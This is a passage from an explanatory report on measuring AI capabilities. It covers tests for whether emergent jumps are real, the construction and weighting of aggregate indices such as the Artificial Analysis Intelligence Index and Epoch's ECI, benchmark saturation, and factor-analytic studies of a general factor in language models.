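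A made-up example shows how training one model per size can mislead. Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful ones 90%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average score then rises steadily, from about 14% to 39%, 65% and 86%. But someone who trains one model per size has about a 75% chance of getting a graph with a single jump from 5% to 90%, at the second, third or fourth size. About one graph in five would show a larger model doing worse than a smaller one.

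Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the clusters came from exact-match scoring. They rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the two clusters remained. This counts against the view that a better metric always reveals smooth progress. Networks needed a minimum size to succeed, and successes appeared abruptly there (at three layers, when the researchers varied depth). But most networks of that size still failed, which counts against the idea that an ability switches on at a fixed size.

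They couldn't train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and erased part of the final layers. They then retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's scores again fell into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around or above 25%.

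The higher cluster starts at chance level, and the models near 0% were failing to answer in the required format, so most of the gap between the clusters comes from format rather than knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that luck can decide whether a model crosses a threshold on a real benchmark, but it provides little evidence about how luck affects reasoning in models trained from scratch at full size.

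Berti and colleagues report a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that is consistent with this. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling models from many developers would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes, so the result describes the average model and can't rule out a jump within one family.

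Researchers who claim that an ability emerges at a given size should therefore report the share of runs that succeed at each size. Even ten runs may be too few to reveal an ability, because if the true success rate is 10%, all ten will fail about a third of the time.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

An average can stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. In the invented scores below, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

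| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 3 | 44% | 16% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The models changed with each increase in size, and performance on hard questions had already begun to improve at the third size. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing happened until the fourth.

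Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real data. They gave MMLU's 14,042 questions to 56 models and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, dipped and rose again. On the hardest, it fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the scale where the overall score began to rise sharply. Five other benchmarks showed the pattern to different degrees.

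One explanation for larger models doing worse on hard questions is that they first learn to solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. Wu and Lo give the example of an MMLU question about the second law of thermodynamics, which asks from where to where heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, which is below chance. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which overlooking the negation doesn't explain, so the example only partly fits the explanation.

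The sorting has a more serious problem, because Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by how well the smaller models did on it and then plotted those same models. Suppose the smallest models give every option about the same probability, and slightly larger ones develop the same arbitrary preferences. Questions where the preference happens to be right will count as easy and show a rise, and the rest will count as hard and show a fall, even if no model has learned anything relevant. One of their "easiest" questions asks roughly what percentage of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which small models are unlikely to have learned.

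Testers can avoid the problem by setting difficulty independently, for example by how often people get a question wrong or how many steps the solution takes. They should also repeat the training runs before interpreting a dip in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues saw average accuracy on a counting task fall over a range of sizes only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs did no worse.

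Wu and Lo also used the split to forecast. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two extrapolations. On three benchmarks, this average predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve. But they located the jump by eye before deciding which models to leave out, and chose curve types to match shapes they had already seen. A forecast made before anyone has trained the larger models would be a much harder test.

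### Removing the examples from the prompt

Many of the early graphs come from few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes solved examples of the task. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up a task from these examples in-context learning. Jumps on twenty different tasks could therefore come from twenty new abilities or from in-context learning alone.

Testers can tell these apart by running the same questions without the examples. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues did this in 2023 with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks, one about Hindu mythology that relied on memory and one that tested grammar using nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning explained the apparent jumps in reasoning.

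The experiment by Elhady and colleagues supports part of this. They wrote a test of in-context learning that used no natural language, with tasks such as finding the largest number in a list. The model trained only on the new language lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples within the first 2,000 training steps, long before its benchmark scores fell behind. The version also trained on English kept over 94% of that ability, and this was the version whose scores jumped. The jump therefore seems to have required the ability to learn from examples.

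Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu's results still apply, since newer models are far stronger. High scores alone can't show whether they do, because models are now also trained to follow instructions, which may have the same effect that examples in the prompt used to have. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing results with no examples, with a few examples and with instructions only, and treating the prompt format as part of the claim.

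A drop in score after removing the examples is also ambiguous, because the examples show the model how to format its answer. A model may answer correctly but lose the point for writing a sentence instead of a letter. Testers can rule this out by describing the format in words, or by ignoring the written answer and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. If the jump still disappears, the larger models have become better at learning from examples. That is a real change, and arguably more interesting than a jump on any single task, but it is different from gaining the ability the task was meant to test.

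### Predicting the jump from smaller models

The 2022 definition also requires that the ability could not be predicted from smaller models. But when smaller models all score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues got around this with finetuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task.

They worked with saved training versions of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four benchmarks on which the two larger models rose above chance during training and the smallest did not (or barely did). They finetuned versions of the smallest model on different amounts of task data. The finetuned models left chance at a higher training loss, meaning earlier in training, and more data moved the point earlier still. The researchers described each curve as

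score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

which is flat at B until the loss falls to E and then rises in a straight line. They modelled how E depends on the number of finetuning examples D as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Finally, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model without finetuning will start to succeed.

On all four benchmarks the prediction came within 0.1 of the true loss. How far ahead it worked depended on the task:

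| Benchmark | What it tests | Training computation at the jump, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues already knew when the larger models had succeeded, so these predictions were retrospective. They made one real forecast, that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from a difficult programming benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. A factor of four is also a short distance to predict ahead. They note that OpenAI has predicted performance 1,000 times ahead in computation on tasks where smaller models already had some success.

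A successful forecast shows that a jump was predictable, even if it was steep, but not that the smaller models already had the ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether finetuning brings out something already in the model or speeds up a change that would have come later. A failed forecast is weaker evidence, because the forecasting method may have been poor. Any claim that a jump was unpredictable should therefore name the method that failed to predict it.

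Outsiders can't run all five checks on a closed commercial model. They can split the questions and change the prompt, and they can change the metric if the developer reveals the model's probabilities. Repeating the training or finetuning earlier versions requires the developer's cooperation.

### What passing all five checks leaves open

A jump is strong evidence that the larger models in a family have a capability the smaller ones lack, and that it appeared abruptly, if the jump remains with partial credit and a large test, shows up in most training runs, occurs on both easy and hard questions, doesn't require examples in the prompt, and surprises even forecasters who finetuned smaller models. But that capability could be only the storage of facts. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain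 size, the models memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and above it they suddenly began to memorise them. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it wasn't created by a scoring threshold.

Failing the checks doesn't count against intelligence either, since a model could come to rely on a compact general rule little by little.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every example the networks saw. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The second rule turns "The dog that is barking was hungry" into "Is the dog that barking was hungry?" Of 80 networks with six layers, most got 100% on new sentences where the two rules give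 different results, and some got 0%. A test using only sentences like those in training could not have distinguished the two groups.

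## How many benchmarks become one score, and what the score hides

A jump on one benchmark is evidence about one kind of task. Public comparisons of AI systems usually rely instead on an aggregate score, a single number computed from results on many tasks or benchmarks. Whoever computes it has to choose the tests, convert their results to a common scale and decide how much each one counts, so two people can get quite different scores from the same results.

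### Weighted averages

The simplest aggregate is a weighted mean. If a model scores sᵢ on benchmark i and that benchmark has weight wᵢ, then

aggregate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates its Intelligence Index this way. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories that count for a quarter each:

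| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 91 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 657 |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts) | 15% | 3,000 |
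| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 |

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Artificial Analysis.

The weights in the table apply to whole benchmarks, so a single task can count for much more in one benchmark than in another. One Terminal-Bench-Science task is worth about 0.21 index points and one HLE-Diamond question 0.01.

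Some results also need converting before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess, based partly on comparing models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 85 Elo points over its predecessor in September then adds about 0.6 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made the same lead add 1.3.

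Each benchmark's scoring rule also affects the index. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, and its tasks average almost 13 criteria. This all-or-nothing scoring makes the index somewhat steeper, although GDP.pdf's 5% weight limits the effect.

### A sum over human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

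| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The rise in the total score from 27% to 57% doesn't show which abilities improved. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 7 came from reasoning about new problems, which matters much more to a claim about intelligence. Three abilities, including the storage of new long-term memories, didn't improve at all.

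The psychological theory supplies the list of abilities, but it doesn't settle how to combine them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights, the treatment of memory and the aggregation rule all remain at the scorers' discretion. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the last of these matters. Fourati objects that an ordinary mean lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another, and replaces it with a family of means:

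M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and weak abilities lower the result more as p falls. GPT-5 scores 58 at p = 1 (a point more than in the table), 16 at p = 0 and 0 at p = −1. Its average score over the whole range is 24.

The figure of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any ability scores zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, one millionth when scores are fractions of 1. A constant of one thousandth would roughly double the 16, and the 24 also depends partly on this choice. Fourati also argues that 24 is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but similar percentages on different tests are weak evidence that the tests measure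 the same thing.

Fourati is still right that a missing ability can matter more than its share of the total suggests. *A Definition of AGI* also concedes that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the ten scores along with the total, which avoids choosing a value of p.

### A fitted scale

A mean is only fair if every model has taken every test. Older models often haven't taken new tests, and developers stop running old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

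score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

To get from a score back to capability, we turn the formula round:

C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

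Suppose α = 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The first is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and the second is about 1 unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. So they are about 3 units apart, whatever the difficulty is. On a steeper benchmark with α = 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

The method can also compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a harder one, and model C scores 88% on the harder one. With α = 1 for both benchmarks, B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B, so C is 4 units above A.

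In practice the links are messier, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best predict the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its steepness to 1, because otherwise many sets of values would fit equally well. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and says that a value is meaningful only when compared with another.

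A fitted scale still involves a choice of weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which they accept is false. The approximation works fairly well for benchmarks with more than 40 results, where its predictions account for about 81% of the variation in scores. This makes the scale useful for ranking models, but it doesn't establish that a single general factor exists or that each unit represents an equal amount of ability.

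### New abilities and opposite profiles

Averages are particularly bad at revealing a new ability. Suppose a benchmark averages 50 equally weighted tasks, and a larger model scores 90% on one task where a smaller model scored 0%. If the other scores stay the same, the average rises by only 90/50 = 1.8 points. An aggregate score that changes smoothly with model size is therefore poor evidence that no ability has appeared suddenly.

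A fitted scale has a similar problem, because it gives each model only one value of C. A large gain on one benchmark may barely change C and instead show up as a gap between the predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. These gaps are worth examining, along with the index, when looking for an emergent ability.

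Models with the same total can also be good at different things. Raschka (2026) lists the four category scores behind Mistral Large 4's Intelligence Index total of 26.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A model with the knowledge work and science scores swapped would get the same total, but a laboratory and an accountancy firm should not treat the two models as interchangeable.

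The top-scoring model can still have a serious weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering eleven fields but judged it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field, so results for individual fields are less certain than the total.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within one benchmark, as they did with MMLU's easy and hard questions. AA-Omniscience gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But when it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time instead of declining, up from 63.6%. The net scores are

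67.2 − (32.8 × 0.726) ≈ 43.4 for Fable 5.1, and

65.4 − (34.6 × 0.636) ≈ 43.4 for Fable 5.

The newer model answered more questions correctly but was less likely to decline when it didn't have the answer. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong answers a weight of 5%. With those weights, the newer model gains about 0.2 points for accuracy and loses 0.45 for giving wrong answers instead of declining, so the older model would score slightly higher.

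### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone reaches, that their scores no longer show which is better. In a plain average, a saturated test adds almost the same amount to each of these models' scores. If a model already scores 98% on ten of 50 equally weighted tests, perfect scores on all ten would raise its mean by only 0.4 points. Models may still be improving in ways that harder questions would reveal.

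Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. For each of 60 language benchmarks they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by its standard error (the size of gap that chance could easily produce) and calculated

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

A result near 1 means that chance could explain the gap. They found high saturation, 0.7 or more, in 29 of the 60.

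That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance variation. They treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. Treating these as 100 questions gives a standard error of 3.6 points and a saturation of 0.74, which is high. Using all 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.36 points and a saturation of practically zero. When they switched to full test sizes, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

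We can't tell from saturation alone why the scores have bunched together. The models may have mastered the task, or faulty questions may prevent any model from scoring higher. Top models can also bunch together at a low score, and the formula cannot distinguish this from mastery. Akhtar and colleagues call low-score bunching stagnation, and think a new kind of model could make such a test useful again.

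The fitted scale handles saturation better than a mean does, but it can't recover information that a test no longer provides. With α = 1, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%. One wrongly marked question in a hundred could therefore look like a large difference in capability if no harder test were available. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which almost every model fails.

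Index makers replace tests once models saturate them. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for this reason in September 2026. For version 5 of its index, it also cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40, removing 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the shorter one.

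Changing the tests keeps the index useful for comparing current models but breaks comparisons over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. A month later, it scored 51 on version 4.3 because the tests were harder. The ranking also changed. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but the two tied at 53 after Artificial Analysis replaced two tests.

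### What aggregates do well

Averaging reduces noise. If nine equally weighted tests each have an independent error of about 3 points, their mean has an error of about 3/√9 = 1 point. An aggregate of reasonably varied tests is therefore better than any single test for judging which of two models is generally more capable. Errors that all the tests share, such as those caused by a prompt format that one model handles badly, don't average out.

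A fitted scale also makes it possible to compare models released many years apart. Early models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and nearly all recent ones would get full marks on WinoGrande, so neither test could show the whole trend. Ho and colleagues linked them through tests of intermediate difficulty and estimated that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year up to late 2025, roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

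Such a series can help detect a change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of leading models, using an algorithm to choose where the lines met. In spring 2024, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They also cite a separate measure by the evaluation group METR, based on how long people need for tasks that models can complete. The length of those tasks had been doubling every seven months, but in 2024 the doubling time fell to about four months. The agreement between the two measures makes a real acceleration more likely.

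However, the method gives many false alarms. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method detected all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

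### What to publish beside the number

The most useful addition is item-level results, a record of which questions each model got right. Other researchers could then apply different weights, separate easy questions from hard ones and check whether the new successes are all of one kind. Ho and colleagues had to work with benchmark averages because many developers release nothing more detailed. Secrecy is an obstacle, since 60% of the Intelligence Index is now based on questions or answers kept private to make cheating harder. But a company could keep the questions private and still publish which ones each model got right or wrong, identifying each question by its number and type.

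If that is impossible, the publisher should at least give the score for each ability or benchmark, the weights, and the version of the index. Epoch AI offers separate capability scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

The total also needs a margin of error, because the Intelligence Index gives large weights to several small tests. If a model scores around 50% on each benchmark, the choice of tasks alone gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, before counting AA-Briefcase. The error in the difference between two models' scores may be smaller because they face the same tasks, and it could be calculated from item-level results. Grading adds more uncertainty. When Artificial Analysis changed the AI models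 that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test in August 2026, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. A one-point lead, like the one Claude Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra, is too small to settle which model is more capable.

Finally, the publisher should describe the harness, the software that sets a model's memory, tools and prompts during a test. Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark, gives models the original document, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text first and uses a different AI model as judge. Artificial Analysis therefore warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

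The harness can even affect which model answers. Anthropic's safety system for Claude Fable 5 can pass sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly scientific questions, and the combined system took first place with 64.9. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score is right for a customer who will use the combined system, but anyone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs the separate results.

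## Whether the score measures one ability, and whether it measures an amount

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57. Concluding that Fable 5.2 is generally more capable assumes that the nine benchmarks have something in common, which the total measures. The claim that it is 14% more capable also depends on ability coming in amounts and on the index measuring those amounts. Psychologists have argued about both assumptions for over a century, and researchers have recently begun to apply methods from psychology to language models.

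### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis grew out of this idea. In its simplest form it assumes that

score on test i = λᵢ × g + errorᵢ,

after rescaling every test so that its scores have the same spread. The number λᵢ is the test's "loading", which measures how closely the test follows the common factor. The factor accounts for λᵢ² of the variation in scores on that test, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. Researchers work backwards from the correlations, using a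 computer to find loadings that reproduce them. If one factor can't do this, they add more.

A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, including the errors. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, this first component captures

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With four unrelated tests that is 25%, and with four tests that correlate at 0.9 it is 92.5%. The percentage is therefore mostly another way of stating the average correlation.

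These percentages also describe differences between models. If a factor accounts for 75% of the variation, this doesn't mean that three quarters of any one model's ability is general. An ability that every model has equally, or that none has, adds nothing to the variation. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, so comparing them can't show whether memory correlates with other abilities.

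### One factor, three or eight

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation among models on two public leaderboards, the larger of which had 1,232 models. A later study by Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a lower share, about 66%, on 12 tests, which had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed redundant ones until 591 were left, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, as in people. But the tests didn't divide that way, and the only other factor they found combined reading and writing with knowledge.

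*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found much the same in newer data. Across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%. The sample runs from tiny models to the best available, and such a wide range of ability pushes correlations up, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models are more general than people.

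Other studies have found more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, using 60 models and 44 tasks.

The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues used an old rule that keeps any factor accounting for more variation than a single test, along with a target of 85% of the variation in total. With 60 models and 44 tasks, more than a dozen factors would pass the old rule even if the scores were random numbers. A stricter method, parallel analysis, shuffles the scores and keeps only factors larger than those in the shuffled data. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* applied both rules to nine models and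 six benchmarks, and only the old rule kept a second factor.

Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, which tends to spread any general ability across all of them. Burnell and colleagues allowed correlations, and found that comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51. Eight skills and one general factor can therefore both describe similar data. The choice between them depends on the purpose, and a company picking a model for legal summaries, for example, will get more from the eight skills.

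A factor is also general only across the tests used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted psychological tests, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the usual benchmarks leave out something important.

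### Whether the general factor has weakened

*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, by David Krakauer, one of the researchers who proposed the "more with less" criterion, asks whether the general factor has changed over time. It follows four benchmarks (MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test) through four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
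|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* attributes the peak to every developer following the same recipe of larger models and more data. Developers then began to specialise, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period.

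The fall to 64% is based on four models, which the paper acknowledges is too few for a significance test. The paper puts more weight on the earlier fall, but that evidence is also weak, because with samples of eight and seven models, the correlation between two tests could easily drop from 0.90 to 0.73 by chance. Saturation could also have contributed, because bunched scores correlate less even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. When the paper pools all the models instead of separating them by period, the first component stays above 90% throughout.

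The paper also argues that specialised abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is accounted for. After the first component is removed from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. But removing the component would produce an average of about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on others. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests that two narrower groups of skills exist alongside whatever is general.

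### What could produce a general factor

A single ability that models use on every test would produce a general factor, but so would several other things. Psychologists therefore distinguish psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests can produce the pattern without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated small skills and each test uses a random 700 of them. Two tests will share about 490 skills, so their scores will correlate at 490/700 = 0.7, close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. Kilov's archipelago of specialised modules could therefore produce a strong general factor if most tests depend on many of the same modules.

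Another possibility is that developers improve everything at once. Later models do better than early ones on every test, so any sample that covers several years will show high correlations. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* checked this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. General progress over time therefore explains some of the factor but not most of it. At any given date, though, some developers may have more money and better staff, and do better on everything for that reason.

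Shared training data is harder to assess. Text that every model was trained on can't explain why some models do better than others, but training on more or cleaner text could raise all of a model's scores together. Testing this would require training models of the same size on different data and seeing which scores move together, which none of these studies did.

### Separating size from capability

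Model size is the easiest of these explanations to check, and Kearns examined it most closely, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. On average, scores on two tasks correlated at 0.64. When Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated what was left over, the average fell only to 0.48. By the formula above, a first component would still account for about half of the variation. Some of that may still come from scale, because models with the same number of parameters can differ in how much data and computation went into training them.

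Kearns also built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences a few underlying capabilities and those capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores:

capabilities = w × log(size) + remainder,

scores = L × capabilities + error.

Here w describes how strongly size affects each capability, and L holds the loadings. The model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It splits one dominant factor into three:

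| Version of the analysis | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. But the table shows that the factor broke up when Kearns changed the curve, and that adding size made almost no further difference. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. The three new factors may be levels of difficulty on a single scale rather than separate abilities, because their scores start to rise at successively larger model sizes and the third depends on tasks with many steps.

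Including size improved two measures that reward accuracy and penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of how well the model reproduced the data. Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and predicting the top fifth of scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Predicting from size alone was much worse, with an error of 3.56. This is good evidence that the estimated capabilities contain useful information that size does not, and so that the shared variation reflects more than model size.

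None of this settles whether language models have a general ability. The pattern is real, and neither time nor the number of parameters explains it away, but either a common mechanism or a large set of overlapping skills would produce it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from inside the model.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

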